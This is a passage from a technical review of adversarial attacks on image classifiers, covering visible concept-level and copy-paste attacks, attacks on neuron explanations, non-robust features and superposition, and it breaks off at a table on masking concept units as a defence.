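Visible changes to meaningful features can make a classifier return a wrong label, and in the most informative cases a person can predict the mistake. For example, someone who knows what a scene classifier has learned can paste an igloo into a photograph of a corridor and expect the label "clean room". But as in the tests that switched a generator's concepts, the new label may be right after a visible change. Attacks limited to small pixel changes mostly avoid this problem.

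Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, count an attack as successful only if $C(x') \neq O(x')$, where $C(x')$ is the classifier's label for the altered image $x'$ and $O(x')$ is the label that an "oracle", such as a person, would give it. Most experiments measure whether the classifier's label changed or reached a chosen target, which is easier, and rely on other evidence that a person would disagree with the classifier's label.

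### Shifting one image toward another

Schneider and Apruzzese (2022), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*, wanted images to influence people as well as classifiers. They imagine a seller who alters a product photograph so that a search engine mistakes the product for an expensive brand and buyers find it more appealing. They argue that a slightly confusing picture may arouse less suspicion than an absurd error by the classifier on a picture that looks unaltered.

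The method starts with an original image $X_O$ and a target image $X_T$ from another class. In the most direct version, the attacker runs both through the classifier up to one of its last layers, blends their activations $a$, and uses a decoder $R$, a network trained to turn activations back into pictures, to produce the altered image:

$$X_A = R\left(b\,a(X_O) + (1-b)\,a(X_T)\right), \qquad \|X_A - X_O\|_2 < \eta$$

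If a unit is 0.2 on the original and 1.0 on the target, setting $b = 0.75$ moves it to 0.4. Lowering $b$ moves the picture further toward the target, so the attacker searches for the lowest $b$ that keeps the visible change within the limit $\eta$. The published pseudocode moves $b$ in the wrong direction at each step, but the reported distances are just under the limits, so the experiments probably used the correct search.

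This version worked worst. The classifier's activations keep little beyond what classification needs, so the decoded picture already differs from the original before any shift, and this difference uses up much of the budget. The best version that didn't blend raw pixels used the activations only to simplify the original image. It decoded them into a picture, then blended that picture with the target inside a separate autoencoder, which compresses and restores images.

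Schneider and Apruzzese built the images on VGG-11 and also tested them on two other networks. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The figures give the share of altered images that each network still assigned to the original class:

| Where the images were blended | MNIST: VGG-11 / VGG-13 / ResNet-10 | Fashion-MNIST: VGG-11 / VGG-13 / ResNet-10 |
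|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 8% / 11% / 9% | 42% / 44% / 41% |
| Classifier's activations | 44% / 41% / 42% | 64% / 62% / 62% |
| Autoencoder, with the target simplified | 28% / 26% / 27% | 57% / 58% / 56% |
| Autoencoder, with the original simplified | 21% / 20% / 20% | 53% / 53% / 51% |

The attack transferred almost perfectly, whereas invisible attacks usually lose much of their strength on unseen networks. This is probably because many pictures had acquired features of the target class. On MNIST, the images in the last row were closer in pixel space to the target image (an average distance of 20.4) than to the original (24.7). Blending the raw pixels, which uses no information about the classifier, changed more labels and transferred just as well. On Fashion-MNIST, the altered images stayed closer to the original (14.9) than to the target (25.2), so more of those label changes may be errors.

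Schneider and Apruzzese did not test how people labelled the images. They inspected the images themselves and report that some differed only subtly from the original, some mixed both classes, and some looked like "forged" members of the target class. In a few altered nines, the loop had faded so much that the digit could pass for a one. A forged picture may still help a dishonest seller, but it isn't evidence that the classifier made a mistake. The accuracy figures combine forged pictures with the others, and only human labels could separate them.

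### Predicting the mistake from a unit's explanation

Pasting a whole object into a picture makes the right answer easier to judge. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, chose the object by reading descriptions of hidden units. They extended network dissection to describe a unit with a logical formula instead of a single concept. For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", but the longer formula showed it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another unit matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

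These units feed directly into the class scores, so if an edit raises one unit's activation and leaves the other units unchanged, each class's score changes in proportion to the unit's weight for that class. Mu and Andreas looked at the units with the largest weights for a class, picked one whose description didn't seem to fit the class, and edited a photograph to activate or suppress it. They call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples.

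One unit that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label to "clean room". The unit for water that isn't blue supported "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the label to "grotto". The blue water also caused errors in several other networks trained on Places365, which led Mu and Andreas to suspect a bias in the training photographs. The igloo did not work across networks, so its effect probably reflects something peculiar to the ResNet-18.

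A corridor with an igloo in it is still not a clean room, so the new label is clearly wrong. Recolouring the water is less clear-cut, because colour may be a legitimate clue to the kind of place. Mu and Andreas dealt with this problem more explicitly in a language task, where a model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it, or doing neither. They changed the second sentence from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which no longer followed from the first but didn't contradict it either. They updated the correct answer after the edit, so the model's output of "contradiction" counts as a real error.

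The image examples are good evidence that the classifier uses the feature, because Mu and Andreas described the unit first and then used the edit to test that description. Without the description, few people would guess that adding an igloo to a picture of a corridor makes the classifier label it a clean room. But Mu and Andreas made the examples by hand and give no success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted objects, very small objects did not change the label. The igloo worked reliably at larger sizes, but an edit that changed the label of a street to "fire escape" worked less reliably.

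The evidence about the unit is weaker, because an igloo changes the activations of many of the layer's 512 units. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their explanations as causal proof. Establishing the unit's role would require a test such as activation patching.

### Finding clues with an image generator

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first found an attack that succeeded, then inspected it for clues about the classifier. Their main method makes a visible patch with BigGAN, a network that generates pictures. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the generator's hidden activations and adjusts it to minimise

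$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[L\left(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{target}}\right) + L_{\text{reg}}\right]$$

Here $A$ inserts the patch into image $x$ at position $l$ after a transformation $t$, such as blurring or rotation. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class, and the second discourages noisy textures. Averaging over many photographs and positions prevents the patch from depending on one background.

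The "features" in this attack belong to the generator. The objective includes the classifier's output but none of its hidden units, so the attack differs from a standard output attack only in that its changes are visible and not limited to a small pixel budget. Searching through the generator instead of the pixels produces patches with recognisable shapes that people can describe.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues added "disguise" terms to the objective to keep the target class out of the patch. These terms reward a patch for looking realistic and for clearly resembling some class other than the target. The researchers compared several versions of the method on an ImageNet ResNet-50. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the network did not classify as the target when the patches were shown alone. Each patch covered one-sixteenth of the image. As a control, they pasted in real photographs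 of the target class, shrunk to the same size, and the network's average confidence in the target was only 0.0024. A patch that reliably produces the target label must therefore do more than show a small example of the class.

The disguises were imperfect. One patch for "pufferfish" looked like a crane but had colours and patterns like a pufferfish's, which may become more prominent when the patch is small. The filter used to check the disguises also relied on the network's judgement instead of people's, so some patches may have resembled the target class more than it detected.

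The attack could also work when the patches were printed and photographed. The team made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten best and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The average confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318, so the effect varied widely even among selected patches. Transfer between networks was less reliable: many patches trained on a group of other networks failed on the unseen ResNet-50, though a sizeable fraction reached an average confidence above 0.1.

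Patches that made the ResNet-50 classify bees as flies often contained coloured circles, which suggested that a traffic light might have the same effect. The network classified one photograph as a bee with 55% confidence. After the team pasted in a traffic light, it classified the image as a fly with 97% confidence. Other patches suggested that blue objects would make the network mistake Indian elephants for African ones, and pasting in a blue object confirmed this. The patches also revealed that the network associated barbershops with striped poles, which is sensible, and bikinis with a particular type of skin, which the team considers a harmful bias.

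A generated patch might work through a subtle pattern that people overlook. The paste tests address this by using photographs of natural objects, such as a traffic light, which contain no pattern optimised against the classifier. There is also little doubt that the classifier is wrong, since a person might answer "bee" or "traffic light" but not "fly". However, the team tried up to ten natural objects for most of these attacks and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which confidence in the target rose most, so the examples show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

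### Searching for objects at scale

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates the step from adversarial patch to natural object. Its method, SNAFUE, generates patches that push one class toward another and records their activations in the layer before the class scores of a ResNet-18. It then searches 265,457 natural images for those with the most similar activations, excluding any for which the target class is among the network's top ten guesses. It tests 300 of the remaining candidates and keeps the ten that most increase confidence in the target class. The search resembles invisible feature mimicry, except that the attacker chooses an existing picture instead of altering pixels.

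SNAFUE found objects that worked in all nine earlier ImageNet copy-paste attacks the team knew of. It also found that pasting in a cat makes the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and pasting in a young child makes it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. Both mistakes probably reflect what appeared together in the training photographs. Other mistakes, such as associating black-and-white birds with killer whales, are harder to trace to the data.

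In a broader test, the team took photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tried to make the network label them as each of the five classes it most often confused with the original class. Of the 50,000 selected images, 6.9% succeeded on at least half of the source photographs, compared with 10.4% of pieces cut from real pictures of the target class and selected in the same way. An object from elsewhere was therefore often nearly as effective as a piece of the target.

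Part of this success may come from images that show something like the target. In an attack from "hippopotamus" to "Indian elephant", SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants, which had passed the filter because the network could tell the two species apart. Calling the result an Indian elephant is a much smaller mistake than calling a bee a fly. The method did poorly on attacks between unrelated classes, which are a stricter test. In attacks from ten kinds of clothing to ten kinds of traffic-related object, only one of 1,000 selected images worked on at least half of the photographs.

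A descriptive patch is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this by planting 12 known flaws in a network. One flaw made the network label pictures containing a fork as "cicada". They then showed people images from nine methods and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. They tested each method with 100 people, and all the methods combined with another 100. Generator-based patches and SNAFUE were among the most helpful methods, but none led people to the right answer more than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

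Pictures made to activate individual hidden neurons helped less in finding the planted flaws than pictures made to activate the output for the wrong class. The team suggests that the network uses several neurons together to recognise a trigger, and that many of the neurons it displayed had little to do with the flaw. Planted flaws tend to be strong associations, so natural ones may be harder to find. If a person sees coloured circles in a patch and suspects that the classifier associates traffic lights with the wrong class, they still need to test this with a picture of a traffic light.

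### Keeping the object and changing everything else

*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" in a different sense, to mean the identity of the depicted object, such as one particular corgi. The attacker keeps the corgi recognisable but may change its pose, the viewpoint or the background. The attack's objective does not include any of the classifier's hidden units.

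They describe the attack as drawing an image from the product of two probability distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{target}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid \text{concept})$$

The first, $p_{\text{vic}}$, is higher for images that the classifier assigns to the target class. It is proportional to the classifier's probability for that class, raised to a power that sets the strength of the attack. The second, $p_{\text{dis}}$, is higher for images that preserve the original. If it is a bell curve in pixel distance around one photograph, the formula describes a conventional attack with a soft limit on squared distance. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues instead use a distribution that covers many pictures of the same object.

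Suppose only two pictures are possible, the original picture of a corgi and one of the corgi on a beach, and the classifier gives the target class probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. A distribution centred on the original might give the pictures weights of 0.99 and 0.01. With the power set to one, multiplying each weight by the target-class probability gives 0.099 and 0.004, so the attack produces the beach picture only 4% of the time. If the concept distribution gives both pictures a weight of 0.5, the products are 0.05 and 0.20, and the attack produces the beach picture 80% of the time. A wider range of acceptable pictures makes it easier to find one that fools the classifier.

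The paper supports this intuition with a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta D(x,\mu))$, where $D$ is the distance from a centre $\mu$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{vic}} \,\|\, p_{\text{dis}}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{vic}}}[D] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[D]$$

The right-hand side is positive when images favoured by the classifier lie further from the centre on average. Lowering $\beta$ then brings the distributions closer together by widening $p_{\text{dis}}$. The accompanying experiment estimated the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}} \,\|\, p_{\text{vic}})$, which can behave differently. For all 26 objects, this divergence was lower on average with a concept than with a single image, but for some the variation between target classes was larger than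 the average difference. The attack results are more direct evidence.

For each object, the team generated 30 varied pictures from a handful of photographs and trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on them. They then used the classifier to guide the generator toward each of 30 target classes, generating ten images per target and keeping one. Under a "conservative" rule, they took the images for which the classifier ranked the target class highest and kept the one with the lowest confidence in it. Under an "aggressive" rule, they kept the one with the highest confidence. Five annotators judged whether the result showed the same object as the original.

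| Attack | ResNet-50 gives the target label | Judged to show the same item | DenseNet-161 gives the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack, on a single image | 84.2% | 75.8% | 1.7% |
| ProbAttack, on a single image | 59.2% | 80.4% | 0.5% |
| Concept-based, conservative | 97.8% | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.8% | 88.1% | 2.8% |

The attacks used the ResNet-50 and had no access to the DenseNet-161. ProbAttack is the fairest comparison because it uses the same method with one image instead of the concept. Choosing the best of several samples accounts for only part of the gain. With a single sample per target, the success rate was 26.0% for one image and 81.4% for the concept.

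This is the only one of these image studies that systematically asked people whether the attack had preserved the object. But annotators judged only whether the image showed "the same item", and the instructions told them to accept extra accessories, so a picture of the corgi with an object from the target class might pass. The targets included pillows and coffee mugs, which could plausibly appear in a new background. Asking whether the target class was also visible would have shown whether this happened.

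The poor transfer makes it less likely that this happened often. As Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues point out, clear visual evidence of the target class should change other classifiers' predictions too. The altered digits, which did transfer, looked visibly more like the target class. The corgi pictures mostly fool the network that guided their creation, which suggests that the labels are real errors but that the cause is specific to that network. The visible change in pose or background may contribute, or the guidance may have added subtle patterns that matter more. Recreating the same pose and background without guidance from the classifier would help distinguish these explanations.

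## Why does a concept unit respond when the concept is absent?

When the C&W attack made a classifier label a photograph of a ski resort "bedroom", the unit that matches beds became more active, although the photograph contained no bed. The label "bed" may overstate what the unit detects. The unit may also respond to faint patterns that people don't notice but that accompany beds in ordinary photographs. Or the layer may represent more features than it has units (superposition), so that an attacker can raise one feature by changing others.

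### Labels that claim too much

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its IoU with some concept reached 4%, which is a lenient standard. Each unit is active on 1% of positions, so if beds also fill 1% of the image area, the overlap $o$ for a unit that only just passes satisfies

$$\frac{o}{1\% + 1\% - o} = 4\%$$

which gives $o \approx 0.077\%$. Less than 8% of the region where the unit is active then shows a bed. For a concept that fills 5% of the area, the share is 23%. Chance would produce 1% and 5%, so such a unit does carry information about the concept, but most of its active region lies elsewhere. The true match is probably somewhat better than this, because the segmentation model misses some objects and a 14 by 14 map blurs their edges. On the other hand, the label takes no account of anything below the unit's top 1% of activations, although weaker activations also feed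 the class scores.

A unit's label can also change when the network does not. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the images that network dissection uses to label units, then relabelled the units of a VGG-16 scene classifier. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the images looked unchanged. Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed the labels of 41.6% of the units in the last convolutional layer, but only 2.0% of those in the seventh. Gaussian noise changed about 18% in the last layer.

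The 41.6% figure is 213 of 512 units, so it covers the whole layer, including units that never matched any concept well. If "bed" scores 5.0% for a unit and "sofa" 4.9%, a trivial change can reverse their order and change the label. A switch from "bed" to "sofa" also counts the same as a switch from "bed" to "bus". The noise test is therefore good evidence that many labels were chosen by a small margin, but it doesn't establish that 41.6% of detectors detect something other than their labeled concept.

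Srivastava and colleagues also designed an attack on the labels. For a unit labelled "bus" that the attacker wants to relabel "bed", it alters each chosen image to solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \bar{a}_{\text{bus}}(x+\delta) - \bar{a}_{\text{bed}}(x+\delta)$$

where $\bar{a}_c$ is the unit's average activation over the pixels that show concept $c$. The attack makes the unit respond less to buses and more to beds, with PGD as the search method. Changing fewer than 10% of the images gave new labels to 70.6% of the tested units in the last convolutional layer at a budget of 2/255, and to 96.1% at 4/255. Imposing a particular label was harder and succeeded for 7.8% and 49.0%. These percentages fit a sample of 51 units, so they aren't directly comparable with the noise results for all 512. In one case, altering 2,532 of 63,296 images by at most 3/255 turned a bus unit into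 a "bed" unit with an IoU of 0.17.

This attack is weaker evidence than the noise test that the original labels were wrong. It succeeds because small pixel changes can make a bus unit respond to beds, and that response is what needs explaining. The attack does show that a unit's label depends on the images used as well as on the unit, so someone who supplies the images can choose the label. Brown and Kvinge attacked concept directions in a similar way, by perturbing the example images that define a concept.

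Someone who controls the network can also mislead the labelling. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) examined the common practice of naming a unit after the images that activate it most. They fine-tuned AlexNet with a loss that kept its predictions close to the original ones while pushing each unit's activation toward zero on the ten images that had activated it most. In the last convolutional layer, other images replaced all the original top images, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, to 56.2%. Another of their attacks, *push-up*, aims to put images the attacker chooses among every unit's top images.

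Nanfack and colleagues also measured whether any altered unit had come to resemble a different original one, because units might have exchanged roles during the fine-tuning. They call this the "whack-a-mole problem". Even without such an exchange, ten images are a tiny part of what a unit responds to, and its behaviour on the rest may have changed little. The result is stronger evidence against naming units by their top images than against network dissection, which compares regions across the whole image set. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) extends this kind of attack to visual circuits, groups of connected units that people study together.

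An overstated label can't fully explain the ski resort example. If the bed unit actually responds to beds, sofas and anything quilted, that would explain its activity in a furniture shop, but not why it responds to a snowy slope only after an invisible change to the image.

### Patterns that predict the label but escape notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the invisible change contains real evidence for the wrong class. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

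$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* helps predict the label, but a small adversarial change to the input can reverse its correlation with the label. For example, a faint texture might brighten certain pixels by 0.01 in every photograph of a bedroom and darken them by 0.01 in all others. It would predict the label perfectly, but an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 4/255, or about 0.016, could reverse it in any picture. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using such a texture.

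To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels didn't match the visible content. They altered each image so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then labeled it with that class. In one version the new labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog was labeled "cat" and every cat "bird". They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A classifier that had learned from the visible content would have called the test dogs "cats" and scored close to zero. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

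On this account, photographs of beds contain faint patterns as well as the visible shape of a bed, and training made the unit respond to both. The attack adds the patterns to an image without adding the shape. The unit's response is then a mistake only by human standards, because the patterns did predict beds in the training photographs.

Some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one network rather than a pattern in the data. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial images that do not transfer to other networks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new classifier did not learn to recognise ordinary photographs. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepted that such "bugs" exist, but replied that the original thesis requires only that some adversarial examples are features. Both positions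 are consistent with the evidence. Nakkiran had to design his attack to avoid transfer, so his result doesn't show how often an ordinary PGD or C&W perturbation is a bug.

Another objection is that the hidden patterns may be useful only in some kinds of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests them in other kinds, including methods that learn from images without labels. Non-robust features that worked well for supervised classifiers were of little use there, whereas robust features carried over. So the patterns may be real regularities that only a network trained to predict labels picks up. That would weaken the claim that they are general properties of the images, but it would hardly matter for the bed unit, which is part of such a network.

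### Recognisable shapes in perturbations

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) found, in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, that the non-robust account is only partly right to describe the patterns as incomprehensible to people. They ran untargeted attacks on 270 networks using 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they attacked every network with ten copies that had slightly different random noise, then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. Averaging largely cancelled out the noise in the separate perturbations and often left a recognisable outline, such as the contour of a shark.

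People who saw only the averaged perturbations from BIM chose the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A VGG-16 not used to make the perturbations chose the correct class for 56.0% of them, but for 5.5% of perturbations from a single network.

Menn and colleagues distinguish two effects. In *masking*, which dominates in untargeted attacks, the perturbation resembles a negative of the object and lowers its contrast. In *generation*, more common in targeted attacks, the perturbation adds features of another class. These pixel-level effects closely correspond to suppression and promotion in hidden units. If the perturbation on the ski slope contains a faint drawing of a bed, the concept isn't absent, and the bed unit is detecting a bed at a contrast too low for people to notice.

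The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks. With every pixel value changed by 0.02, they reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations made on one ResNet-50 reduced it to 63.3%. Applying only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline left accuracy between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while applying only the part outside it left accuracy between 60.6% and 69.0%. The part inside the outline, which contains the recognisable shape, therefore does more damage. But this test counts everything inside the outline as recognisable, including any meaningless texture, so it doesn't show what the harmful change looks like.

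Averaging across 270 networks also keeps what they have in common and discards what is peculiar to each. The bed unit belongs to one network, and the attack that changed its activation used only that network's gradients. VGG-16 scored near chance on single-network perturbations, which suggests that recognisable shapes are only a small part of such an attack or are too incomplete to identify. The experiment is good evidence that perturbations contain some human-readable content, but weaker evidence that this content changes a particular unit's activation.

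### How features can share a layer

Superposition explains the problem by how the network stores information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of this research, illustrates it with a layer of two units that stores three features. The layer's activations are points in a plane, and each feature is an arrow in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature, the network projects the current point onto that feature's arrow and sets negative results to zero. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½, which become zero. The two units therefore store three features without error as long as no more than one is present. If all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel and the layer is in the same state as for an image that contains none of them.

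With five features spaced evenly around the plane, an attacker can raise one through others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and its arrow is at an angle $\theta_{ij}$ to the arrow for feature $j$, then the reading for $j$ before negative values become zero is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \cos\theta_{ij}$$

The first term is what the reading should be, and the sum is *interference*. Suppose the arrow for "bed" lies between those for "cloud" and "fence", 72 degrees from each, where the cosine is 0.31. An image with no bed but with cloud and fence at 0.8 gives a bed reading of

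$$0 + 0.8(0.31) + 0.8(0.31) \approx 0.49$$

The two arrows add up to a point exactly on the bed arrow. The layer's state is the same as if the input contained only a faint bed, so every later layer responds the same way in both cases.

This arrangement works well on ordinary photographs if clouds and fences seldom appear together. Most features are absent from most images, so interference is usually small, and a network can learn a negative constant that cancels the rest. But an attacker can combine features in ways that natural images almost never do. In a real layer with hundreds of units, each overlap may be tiny, but many small contributions add up, as they do across pixels.

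A unit can respond to two unrelated things without superposition. Two features can lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the axes that represent the units. Both units then respond to both features, so the label of a single unit is misleading, but the features don't interfere and a later layer can separate them perfectly.

### Does superposition cause the vulnerability?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests the idea in small networks that must store 100 input features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them, and vulnerability rose with the number stored, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the known weights. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and networks trained without it had about twice the average interference.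 But vulnerability dropped when features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. How the features overlap seems to matter as well as how many there are.

The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of ResNet18 more accurately when the network had been adversarially trained, which the paper interprets as a sign of less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active sparse features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack raised it only to 128. However, an autoencoder may need more features for any activations unlike those in its training data, whether or not the features interfere. The paper acknowledges that it has no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

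Stevinson and colleagues varied how many classes had to share a network's hidden layer, using a synthetic task in which a linear network decides which of several groups of numbers has the largest sum. The correct answer can be recomputed after any attack, so an experimenter can tell whether the network made an error or the attack changed the correct answer. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes along perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and robustness fell as more classes shared the same space.

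Results on this task may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the inputs forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

In vision transformers, interference between classes predicted an attack's side effects best when the layer before the output was narrow. A wide layer can act like a narrow one if its activations vary mostly along a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions and increasing *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

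Although overlap between classes predicts an attack's side effects, it may not be what makes the attack succeed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant whether the layer was narrow or wide. If overlap between the classes in that layer were the main weakness, widening the layer should have made them more robust. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, since the experiment did not remove it.

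Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, challenged the prediction that adversarial training should always reduce superposition. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, calculate the share $p_i$ of the total activation that belongs to each sparse feature, and convert the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

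If four features have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives the level of superposition.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in two-class tasks, at most doubling it. In ten-class tasks, it lowered the number by up to 60%, though wide networks could still gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Object detectors are most common in deep layers, so those layers matter most for a bed unit.

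These results are evidence against the simple rule that fewer features mean more robustness. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference helps attackers, because $F$ counts features without measuring the angles between them, and a network could store more features while arranging them to interfere less. The two attempts to measure superposition in real networks also depend on how well an autoencoder recovers the features, and neither measures interference directly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it is unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

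### Combining hidden patterns with superposition

The non-robust account describes which patterns a network learns, and superposition describes how it stores them, so both can be true. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store, so they overlap less.

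To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of small network, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. He multiplied 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. After ordinary training, it had dropped none at two of these levels.

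The match is perfect partly because of the numbers he chose. The attacker could change the input by a tenth of its average length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. A single perturbation could be several times larger than needed to erase or invent any weak feature, so the network could hardly have kept them. The boundary between robust and non-robust features is unlikely to be this sharp in real photographs. Bereska and colleagues' results also suggest that the chain doesn't hold in every network, since some networks gained features under adversarial training.

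The two accounts explain brittleness differently. In the non-robust account, a pattern is brittle because a small pixel change can reverse it, regardless of how the network uses the pattern. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the label, and brittle otherwise.

The 44% result does not settle this, because *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* explains it without any hidden patterns in the data. If the perturbations consist of many useful features that happen to interfere, a new network can learn those features from the perturbations and apply them to ordinary photographs. This requires the new network to arrange its features in a similar way to the original, which is plausible for networks trained on similar photographs.

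### What would tell the explanations apart

For a particular bed unit, the three explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Overstated label | Unnoticed patterns | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for unaltered photographs without beds that strongly activate the unit | Many, often with a visible theme | Some, which contain the faint pattern | Few, because the interfering features seldom occur together |
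| Check how often the pattern in the perturbation occurs in unaltered photographs | No clear prediction | More often in photographs with beds | No more often in photographs with beds |
| Retrain the network with less overlap between features | Little change | Little change | The attack needs a larger budget |

The second test is the most useful for separating unnoticed patterns from superposition, because it examines the photographs themselves instead of training another network that may share the first one's arrangement. A faint version of the bed's own shape could also produce a positive result in this test, so an experimenter would need to show people the pattern at high contrast, as Menn and colleagues did. The third test is harder to carry out, because widening a layer may also lead the network to learn new features.

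Xu and colleagues found that the units an attack disturbs most tend to match concepts better than randomly chosen units do. If overstated labels were the main cause of false responses, those responses should be concentrated in units that match their concepts poorly, so this finding counts against that explanation.

The finding fits well with the idea that concept units respond to patterns people don't notice. A unit that helps recognise bedrooms is more useful if it responds to every cue that predicts a bed, whether or not people can see that cue. Its activity can therefore closely track the presence of beds in ordinary photographs, even if the faint cues alone can also activate it.

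Superposition allows a unit to be both easy to interpret and open to attack, but doesn't require it. A feature stored without overlap should be easy to interpret and hard to change through other features. When features do overlap, the interference is small on ordinary photographs, so a unit can get a clear label from network dissection and still be open to attack. Its IoU would then be a poor predictor of its sensitivity.

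The link may also have a simpler cause. An attack mainly changes the units that matter most to the class, and Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes tend to match their concepts best. A fair test would compare units with the same IoU and the same effect on the class scores. If superposition is the cause, the most sensitive of these units should be those whose directions overlap most with other features. If unnoticed patterns are the cause, the most sensitive should be those that become least accurate at detecting their concept, relative to their original accuracy, when an experimenter removes faint textures from ordinary photographs.

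## Does protecting concept units make a classifier robust?

Protecting hidden units has so far made classifiers only slightly more robust, and several of the published gains disappeared under stronger attacks. Most of these defences select units by their effect on the class, not by whether they match a concept, so the results are only indirect evidence about the value of protecting concept units.

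### Masking the most sensitive concept units

Xu and colleagues tried the most direct version, *neuron masking*. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152, they took the ten units that were most sensitive to attack and also matched a concept, and set them to zero for every image. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD:

| Units set to zero | Clean images | PGD, 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
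|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 15.7% |
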